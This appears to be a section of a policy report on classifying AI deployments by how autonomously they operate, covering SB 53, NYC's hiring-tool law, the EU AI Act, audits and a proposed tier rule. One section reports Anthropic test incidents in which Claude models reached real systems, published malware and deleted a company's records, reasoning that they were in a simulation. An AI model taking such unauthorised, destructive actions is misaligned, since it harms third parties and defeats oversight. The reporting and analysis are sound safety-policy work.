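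These are good reasons to assess capability first, but not to assess capability alone. ExxonMobil also grades capability first, then separately decides how much autonomy each deployment may have. Once a model is above a capability threshold, the threshold doesn't distinguish between its uses. One team could use the model to summarise meeting notes while another uses it to rewrite the code that trains its successor, and only the second use puts the successor at risk.

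### Words that affect which duties apply

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, turned parts of these voluntary policies into law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it.

Several duties depend on the definition of "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use. Access that is primarily for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. A developer must publish a report on a new model's intended uses before or when it deploys the model, and a large developer must include summaries of the risk assessments. A model that only the developer's own staff use doesn't need this report.

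Calling a system a "research preview" should not affect whether it counts as deployed. If a company gives customers a preview to use in their work, that is deployment, but giving the same preview to a few specialists to look for faults probably isn't. A preview for 500 companies that use it every day and also send back comments is harder to classify, because the developer could claim that evaluation is the primary purpose. An inspector could test that claim by checking what those companies do with the preview.

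The company policies have similar gaps. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover "publicly deployed" models and some "internally deployed" ones, but a preview for a few chosen partners doesn't clearly fit either description. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before general availability, which leaves it unclear whether a limited release needs one.

SB 53 covers internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to use a frontier model "extensively internally". It must also describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

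These duties give the state information it would otherwise lack, but the developer still makes the classification. The law doesn't define "extensively", and the duty to send summaries covers only assessments the developer has made. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers can't compare them with other evidence.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest but wrong description of how a company uses its models would still need correcting. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

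### Anthropic's simulation incidents

The label "evaluation" had serious consequences at Anthropic in 2026. On 30 July, the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and described the models' behaviour much less favourably.

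The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the exercises, all built by an outside partner, were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is standard for such tests because the safeguards would hide what a model can do.

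The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. No person took part between the model's actions, so coverage was zero. The runs were labelled a sealed exercise, but the models acted on real systems with no human approval and fewer safeguards than a paying customer's agent would have had.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident.

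Nobody has suggested that Anthropic deliberately mislabelled the tests, but the error took months to find. One incident happened in January, and Anthropic identified it only in August, after an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the real internet more obvious, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about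 what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Similarly, an inspector cannot be sure that clerks read each file just because they say they did.

These incidents expose a weakness in policies based on capability. To find out what a model can do, a company has to run it with few safeguards and little interruption, so the tests used to classify a model can be among its most autonomous uses. Yet none of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy depends on whether a test can reach real systems. Under a rule based on how the model operates, someone would have to check for that access before each run instead of trusting the description in the instructions.

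The right label wouldn't have been enough by itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet, and the model also took unauthorised actions there. Anthropic has since added monitoring and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

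SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report these incidents. Running a test isn't deployment. The law counts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a possible catastrophic risk, but only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The duty to report an incident within 15 days mostly depends on actual injury or harm on that scale. It also applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The public therefore learned of the incidents because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found.

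### METR's reviews of the risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which was unreleased and slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that conclusion in October.

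In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

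Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Even so, someone who read only the public report would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

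In early November, METR published a second review, which covered the section on automated research. This time it had access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low.

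The two later reviews support Anthropic's decision to start with capability, since limited capability was METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk from misalignment was low. But that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. In its policy, Anthropic expects that as sabotage becomes harder to rule out, its safety case will depend more on restricting what its models can do internally and monitoring what they do.

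## Checking an organisation's account of itself

METR could test Anthropic's claims about risk because Anthropic gave it material the public never saw. Most outsiders get far less. An inspector who doubts the imaginary bank's tier can draw on seven kinds of evidence, and the bank has at least some control over most of them.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can show | How it can mislead | What it costs |
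|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | The bank | What the bank has promised | They can describe a review that nobody carries out | Little money, and few private details or secrets |
| Interviews | Staff, and managers if they choose who speaks | How people do the work, and why | Staff may protect their jobs or misjudge their own habits | Staff time; candid clerks need anonymity |
| Settings | The bank and its software supplier | The most the agent can do without a person | The bank can change them after the visit | Little money, but they may expose fraud controls |
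| Action records | The bank or its supplier | What happened, in what order and how fast | A click looks the same whether or not the clerk read the file | Storage and analysis; they hold customers' data and track staff |
| Seeded tests | Whoever plants the errors | What share of the planted errors reviewers catch | The errors may be too easy, or someone may warn the clerks | Reviewers' time, and some deception of staff |
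| Complaints | The people affected | Harm that somebody noticed | People who don't know that software decided rarely complain | Cheap to receive, but slow to investigate |
| Inspection | The inspector, within legal limits | Whether documents, records and practice agree | Staff may work more carefully while someone watches | The most money; inspectors see customers' files and trade secrets |

Policy documents are weak evidence of how the bank operates, but an inspector should read them first because they contain the claims to check. "Staff approve every action" is specific enough that one unapproved action would disprove it, while "Staff oversee the agent" is hard to disprove because it fits almost any arrangement.

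Interviews can reveal things that no log records, such as a manager complaining whenever a clerk holds up the queue. The inspector should choose which clerks to interview, and should also try to reach former bank staff, who have less to lose by being frank. Some will have signed confidentiality agreements, so a rule would need to let them speak to an inspector.

A setting's history matters more than its current state, because the bank could start requiring approval for every loan the day before a visit and stop requiring it the day after.

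Action records are most useful when the inspector can compare records from two different systems. Suppose the bank's approval log shows that clerks reviewed 5,000 loans in May, and that clerks can see an applicant's payslips only by opening them in a separate document system. If that system recorded clerks opening payslips for only 300 of those loans, they checked income on at most 6% of them. To hide this, the bank would have to falsify both records consistently. The inspector needs only loan numbers and times to make the comparison, so applicants' payslips can stay private.

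Seeded tests take less work than they might seem to. If a careful review takes ten minutes, 100 planted applications take about 17 hours of clerks' time. The inspector should choose the errors and the dates, because a bank that tests itself has a reason to make the test easy.

Disclosing settings or allowing inspections could expose trade secrets, such as which loans the bank approves with little checking, and a fraudster could use that information. An inspector can usually examine such material on the bank's premises and take away only the findings.

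### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 depends heavily on what organisations decide about themselves. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online, and notify candidates. Violations can cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

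This law is an early attempt to classify deployments by how they operate. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers can lease the same tool and only one of them be covered, because their managers give its scores different weight. But the employer decides how much weight its managers give the score, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said an employer can "unilaterally opt out of it by deciding that the law doesn't apply".

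In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After corrections from employers, the totals were 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

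An employer with nothing on its website wasn't necessarily breaking the law, so the study doesn't show that about 95% of these employers were. Such an employer might not use this kind of tool, or might use one and have decided that the law didn't cover it. It might have emailed the notice to applicants, or posted its documents where the students couldn't find them. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding an audit it had paid for. Some of these would be lawful and others wouldn't, but researchers can't tell them apart from outside. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

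Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed what at least one employer did. Some employers posted statements that they didn't rely *solely* on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law. One published a bias audit with a disclaimer that it believed the tool didn't need one.

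The audits that employers did publish were also suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

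Employers had a financial reason to hold back a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A rule on AI tiers would create the same temptation if it let banks choose whether to publish their catch rates, and those that published would mostly be banks with good rates.

The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it probably underrepresents warehouses, shops and restaurants. The fieldwork also took place only a few months after enforcement began, so some employers may have been late to comply without intending to evade the law.

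### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for enforcement (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

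The shortage of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a perfect helpline would have missed many violations, because a candidate who never got a notice has no particular reason to suspect that software was involved.

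The DCWP had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the auditors. The DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews but hadn't used it. It could also call on the city's technology office, but Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that it didn't consistently ask the office whether a tool was covered.

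All 32 companies were on the list because they had published a bias audit, so they had accepted, at least in practice, that the law applied to them. Neither review tested employers that had decided they were exempt, and those employers matter most for a law based on self-classification.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches the other accounts.

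The agency has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and a new data analysis division. He can issue subpoenas, which could force an employer to show how its managers use a score. The law's first years may therefore be better evidence about weak enforcement than about how self-classification would work under a determined regulator.

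A Connecticut law will also leave employers to judge how much a tool's output influenced an employment decision. From October 2027, they will have to notify people when the output is a substantial factor. The law requires no bias audit, according to Cunningham and Witt.

### Self-classification under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also lets companies classify their own systems, but they must leave a record. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring and credit scoring, that normally count as high-risk and carry strict duties. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also have a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for a person's assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

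Article 6(4) leaves this judgement to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must write down its reasons before it puts the system on the market and hand them over if the authorities ask. It must also register the system in an EU database. In New York, by contrast, an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to disclose that decision.

Suppose the bank bought the three tools that replaced its loan agent from three different suppliers. The tool that scores applicants profiles them, so it can't be exempt. The supplier of the payslip reader could argue that the tool only prepares material for someone else's assessment, and the supplier of the tool that sends refusals could call sending them a narrow procedural task. Each argument might be reasonable for that tool alone, even though the three tools together refuse loans without a person being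 involved.

The provider also makes its judgement before seeing the system in use. It may sincerely sell a tool as preparation for a human decision, but the bank's clerks may then accept whatever the tool produces. New York's employers, by contrast, can find out how their own managers behave, but most lease their tools and can't examine how the software works. A rule would need evidence from both the provider and the organisation using the tool.

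The European Commission proposed abolishing registration for systems that providers judge exempt. The final amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the duty to register but reduced the information providers have to enter. The European Parliament gives lower compliance costs as the reason. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the shorter entries will make it harder for outsiders to track these systems. Even short entries have some value, because they give inspectors a list of companies that claimed the exemption, which the DCWP never had.

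The amendments also postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. A listed system that is on the market before its date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

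This leaves a gap when a deployment changes but its software doesn't. If the bank bought a loan tool in November 2027 and its clerks stopped reading files the following year, the deployment would become more autonomous. That probably wouldn't count as a modification of the system, so the older, looser treatment would continue.

### What agent developers disclose

An outsider checking an AI agent usually starts with what its developer has published. Staufer and colleagues collected this information for 30 agents up to the end of 2025, and their index suggests that the documents describe an agent's controls much better than they describe how anyone uses those controls. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others had no documented way to do this, although they could run by themselves.

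The index gives many products a range of autonomy levels instead of one. Ordinary chat in an assistant may be L1, where the user directs everything, while a research mode in the same product reaches L3 to L5. Agents that businesses build for themselves vary even more. A person lays out the steps at L1 or L2, but the finished agent may start whenever an email arrives and run at L3 to L5. HubSpot, a business software company, requires approval by default for the agents its customers build, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. An inspector would therefore learn little about a particular customer from the statement that "approval is on by default", even though it would be accurate.

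Records of agents' actions are patchy too. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. For many business products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs. If the bank used a product without such monitoring, it might have no action records to show an inspector, even if it was willing to share them.

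For 23 of the agents, there was no public information about third-party testing. Like silence in New York, a blank entry does not show that no testing took place, because a developer may have commissioned tests and kept the results private. The products may also have changed since the index closed.

### Graded outside audits

One remedy for limited public information is to give independent auditors secure access to what companies keep private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes this for the leading AI companies, with checks that continue over time and audits graded by "AI Assurance Levels". These levels rate how much confidence an audit justifies, so they are separate from autonomy tiers, which rate the deployment.

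Grading matters because "audited" can describe very different checks. For the bank, a low grade might mean that an auditor had read the policy and talked to managers. A middle grade might require the auditor to take the settings and logs directly from the bank's systems, and a high grade might also require the auditor to make surprise visits and plant errors. A customer or regulator could then see that a low-grade audit mainly showed that the bank's paperwork was in order. Hsu and colleagues' scheme for financial firms already grades evidence in a similar way.

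*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules under New York City's audit law leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit tests only whether the tool treats groups differently. The employer has already decided that the law applies before an auditor gets involved, so nobody independent checks the classification.

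The most serious objection to outside audits is that the company being audited usually pays for them. An auditor who disagrees with the bank's own tier may lose the client. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution in which third-party auditors, as well as the firms themselves, reported false data. *Frontier AI Auditing* devotes an appendix to this risk and to other ways of paying auditors. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from every bank and assign the auditors itself. Banks would then no longer choose their auditors, but the regulator would need more money and expertise than the DCWP had.

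AI companies can also fairly object to giving auditors deep access. An auditor may see unreleased models and security weaknesses, which makes the auditor a target for thieves. Working on the company's premises reduces that risk, but it lets the company see what the auditor is looking at.

A third difficulty is deciding whom to audit. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent as a joint product when a business builds it on someone else's platform. The platform's provider can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the underlying model. The bank's applicants would learn almost nothing from an excellent audit of the model's developer about whether the bank's clerks read their files. For autonomy tiers, auditing the bank matters more. But a full audit of every small firm that uses an agent would cost far more than it was worth, so regulators would have to save the higher grades for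 deployments that could do serious harm.

### Claims an outsider can test

Outsiders can test what a public product lets an agent do. Anyone with an account can tell a shopping agent to buy something and see whether it asks before paying. One purchase made without asking would disprove a claim that the agent always asks, but a hundred tests without a failure wouldn't prove it, because an agent that skips asking 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Testers should use accounts the company doesn't recognise, because it might treat known accounts differently, as Nate allegedly did by giving investors' orders priority.

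Website owners can test whether an agent identifies itself. ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to its requests, which any site can verify. But six of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site would struggle to tell them from human visitors.

Applicants can sometimes disprove a claim of human review. If the bank says a person reads every file before a refusal, but people who apply at 3 a.m. are refused within 20 seconds, the claim is almost certainly false. Slow refusals don't show that the claim is true, because the bank can program its software to delay them. A claim of full automation is harder for customers to test, because they can't see hidden workers like Presto's.

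Outsiders cannot check coverage, the catch rate, or the systems a company uses only internally. For example, an applicant who sent the bank a payslip with a deliberate error might be committing fraud, and could learn at most that the error had been noticed, not whether the clerk or the software noticed it.

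## Building a classification rule that resists mislabelling

A draft Utah bill on medical AI is one of the closest attempts at a law that classifies AI by how it operates. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted it on 24 November 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises it. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system acts before a provider reviews the case but must follow a protocol approved in advance. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

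A hospital couldn't get the lowest class just by adding an "approve" button, because the draft lists five things that don't count as meaningful review:

- looking at only some of the outputs
- looking at an output once the patient already has it
- making sure that the software worked or that every box on a form is filled in, and nothing more
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
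- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

The draft isn't law, and the office is still asking for comments. Anyone writing a rule for loans, refunds or job applications would have to make many of the same choices, starting with what to assign a tier to.

### What to classify

Two employers can lease the same hiring tool and rely on its scores to very different degrees, so a single tier for the product would be wrong for one of them. Classifying products would still take the least work, because a regulator could classify each product once for all its customers.

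Hsu and colleagues classify deployments, identifying each by its model and version, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and date. If two branches of a bank run the same agent but only one lets it make payments, the bank has two deployments.

A single deployment can still do very different things. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, therefore classify each pair of a task and an action within its workflow. Their proposal for clinical AI has five levels:

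| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Gives information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must authorise for that particular case |
| A3 | Acts within limits, without authorisation for each case |
| A4 | Manages care adaptively |

A hospital assistant that prepares prescriptions for a doctor to authorise and sends appointment reminders by itself would be A2 for the first job and A3 for the second. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) also classifies tasks, not devices, partly because some dental work is much easier to undo than other work. Planning the stages of a set of aligners, for example, carries a different risk from cutting bone. Nobody has yet tested either scheme. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether people would agree on the levels and how much work it would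 take to apply them.

Classifying small units makes it easier to split up a system to get a lower tier. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how a hospital might divide a workflow into tasks such as summarising records, reviewing medication and recommending treatment. The hospital would assign each task a starting tier, then raise the level of review if mistakes could be severe or irreversible. That is sensible for a hospital planning its own safeguards, but a bank could use the same method to describe its loan agent as three harmless tools. Hsu and colleagues deal with this by testing cooperating agents as one system, since one might retrieve data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it.

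A rule could combine these ideas by starting from the consequential action, such as a bank refusing a loan, and working backwards to include every tool and person that contributes to it. The refusal then gets one tier, however many pieces of software produced it. The bank's reminder emails can have a different tier.

### Fixed conditions or weighed factors

Under Utah's five exclusions, as under California's ABC test for employees, failing any one condition decides the classification. Hospitals would know in advance what to avoid. But the rule would treat a doctor who checks every prescription an hour after it goes out the same as one who never checks.

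A rule can account for that difference by weighing several factors, as the judges did with Uber's drivers, but two inspectors may weigh them differently. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing clinical robots on four dimensions, including how far the workflow runs without input and who approves high-risk actions, because a single label can hide differences in oversight. These descriptions would make a good record, but somebody still has to use them to decide whether a duty applies.

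Fixed conditions also have to cover more than a reviewer's powers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), requires high-risk systems to enable their overseers to understand the output and to disregard or override it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines take a similar approach to classification, so adding a person doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

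That excludes reviewers who have no power, but it can still let in inattentive ones. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can observe that a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would override the system when it mattered. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose knee injuries from scans. Excessive trust in the AI accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help.

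A rule can fill this gap by adding a minimum catch rate for reviewers to the fixed conditions, but no figure is the obvious choice. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asks whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis, and answers that nobody knows. Nobody knows what catch rate is good enough for reviewers either. A minimum of 50% is a reasonable starting point, because reviewers who meet it stop at least as many of the errors they see as they let through. It is also demanding, since average catch rates in recent experiments ranged from about 14% to 60%.

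### The default tier and who must disprove it

When there is poor evidence of how a deployment operates, its tier depends on the rule's default. Hsu and colleagues give a deployment with unspecified limits the status "unprofiled", and the firm must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the American Medical Association wants AI agents to earn clinical authority through evidence. That principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to give a system more authority, while a presumption about a deployment's tier would put it on whoever claims that people still make the decisions. In both cases, the organisation running the system would usually have to produce the records.

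EU law is about to apply a similar presumption to harm from AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive. According to Bauer, the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

Presuming the higher tier when approval logs are missing would backfire if that tier moved liability from the bank to the developer, because the bank would then benefit from losing its logs. The default should therefore be whichever tier is worse for the organisation that holds the records. Utah's draft would also reduce the problem by letting a patient recover full damages from anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review, so a hospital and a developer would gain less from disputing which of them was in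 charge.

Under the draft, the law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care, unless the patient showed that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. This presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer. Bank clerks might speak more frankly to an inspector if they had similar protection, but it could also make some of them less careful.

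### Events that force a new classification

Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily void a deployment's profile, including a new area of use, a more consequential type of action, the loss of a critical control, and a model update that could alter tested behaviour. They also suggest a stricter option, in which the profile lapses after a set number of days unless the firm confirms it with new information. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), which proposes classifying robots and AI agents by how people actually use them, suggests reassessing each system after a set period, such as 12 months, or when users report a significant change in how people relate to it.

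The clerks at the imaginary bank stopped reading files even though the software had not changed. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* makes the related point that, in medicine, an unaltered system can become unsuitable for acting alone as the patient's situation changes. A rule on tiers therefore needs triggers based on the reviewers' work, such as a drop in coverage or a sharp rise in cases per person.

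Inspectors should compare these figures with those at the last classification, not with the previous month's. If coverage fell by four percentage points a month, it would go from 80% to 40% in ten months without triggering an alarm set for monthly drops of five points.

### Advance clearance

A company can ask Utah for a temporary agreement before it launches a system that existing rules might not allow. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, officials review the proposal and then consult outside experts. The applicant gives officials a version of the product to test for weaknesses, along with its privacy policy, insurance policy and other documents. The two sides negotiate the terms of the agreement.

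One such agreement covers Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that the system can prescribe by itself, with about 10% of prescriptions sampled for safety. That later phase would have no meaningful review under the definitions in Utah's draft bill. Tanner reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026. The state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot in April, arguing that renewals require clinical reassessment.

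If physicians notice every error and find none in 250 renewals, the true error rate is probably below 1.2% (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05). If they notice only half of the errors, the same result is consistent with a rate of up to about 2.4%. So a regulator that relies on a supervised trial needs to know what share of errors the supervisors catch.

Clearance for a tier would have the same weakness if it relied on how a company expected its staff to behave. It should cover only the facts in the application, and lapse if the staff turn out to work differently from how the application describes.

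### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies, which could be government agencies, non-profits or companies, issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run private tests and, if the agent passed, certify that level as its maximum. A new tool or operating environment could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, though minor updates might get a faster review.

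Certificates would save a lot of duplicated work in checking the limits that software enforces. If an issuer has confirmed that an agent can't make a payment without approval, inspectors don't need to test this again at every bank that uses the agent in the same way.

But the developer who applies for the certificate doesn't employ the clerks. Feng and colleagues treat how to prevent rubber-stamping as an open question for agents at L4, where the user is an approver. They also note that an L4 agent that can earn money after a simple approval poses risks similar to those of a fully autonomous agent that earns money alone. Their framework allows the "user" to be another AI system, so the approver mentioned in a certificate might not be a person. A certificate should therefore count as evidence of the most an agent can do by itself, and the bank should still have to prove what its reviewers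 do.

### Penalties

Suppose proper review would cost the imaginary bank an extra £200,000 a year, and the regulator has a one in ten chance each year of catching the bank if it skips the review. The fine would have to exceed £2 million to make skipping unprofitable. If regular seeded tests raised the chance to one in two, a fine over £400,000 would be enough. More testing therefore allows smaller fines, which courts may be more willing to impose.

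Fines should apply to concealment, such as falsifying logs or telling clerks in advance when a seeded test will happen, and not to honest mistakes about a deployment's tier.

### The assembled rule

For simplicity, this version has only two tiers, separated where Liu and Liu separate A2 from A3.

1. Each type of consequential action gets a tier. The classification covers all the software and people that contribute to the action.
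2. An action qualifies for the lower tier only if a person considers it before it takes effect, that person has the authority, information and time to change it, and the reviewers catch at least half of the errors that an independent tester plants.
3. Until the organisation proves this, the higher tier applies. If the higher tier would benefit the organisation holding the records, the default is the lower one.
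4. The classification lapses after 12 months, or earlier if the software, the permissions or the reviewers' work changes significantly.
5. An organisation can ask for clearance in advance, but only for the facts it describes.
6. Correcting a tier carries no fine if the organisation has described its operation accurately. Concealment does.

No legislature has adopted this combination. Some parts are already law, though often in other fields, and others are published proposals or inferences from the evidence.

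| Part | Existing law | Published proposals | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a tier | New York City's hiring law depends on how each employer uses a tool | Hsu and colleagues (the deployment), Liu and Liu (the task and action) | Working backwards from the action to everything behind it |
| Human review | UK data protection law, for significant decisions about people | Draft criteria from the UK regulator, Utah's draft bill, planted errors in Hsu and colleagues' scheme | A minimum catch rate of one half |
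| Default | Presumptions in employment and product liability law | The "unprofiled" status | Choosing the tier that is worse for whoever holds the records |
| New classification | The EU's AI Act has a trigger for substantially modified systems | Expiry dates and lists of changes | Triggers based on reviewers' work |
| Clearance | Utah's agreements, some tax clearances | Autonomy certificates | Clearance for a tier |
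| Penalties | Lower US tax penalties after disclosure | Grace periods in *Beyond Tools and Persons* | No fine for an honest misclassification |

### An invented refund agent

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's policy reads "staff approve refunds". Its AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, pays 6,000 automatically and sends the other 4,000 to staff with a recommendation. An inspector plants 100 wrong recommendations to pay, such as refunds for parcels that customers never sent back, and staff catch 12.

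stop rate = 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.048, or 4.8%

If 200 of the month's refunds would be wrong and are spread evenly, 80 reach staff, who stop about ten. The retailer pays the other 190. Because the test used only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, which gives a stop rate between about 3% and 8%. Even if the agent picked out the doubtful cases, as the retailer might argue, and every error reached staff, they would stop only about 12%.

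UK data protection law would probably not apply to most of these refunds, because refusing one rarely has a significant effect on the customer. The tier would depend on a new rule.

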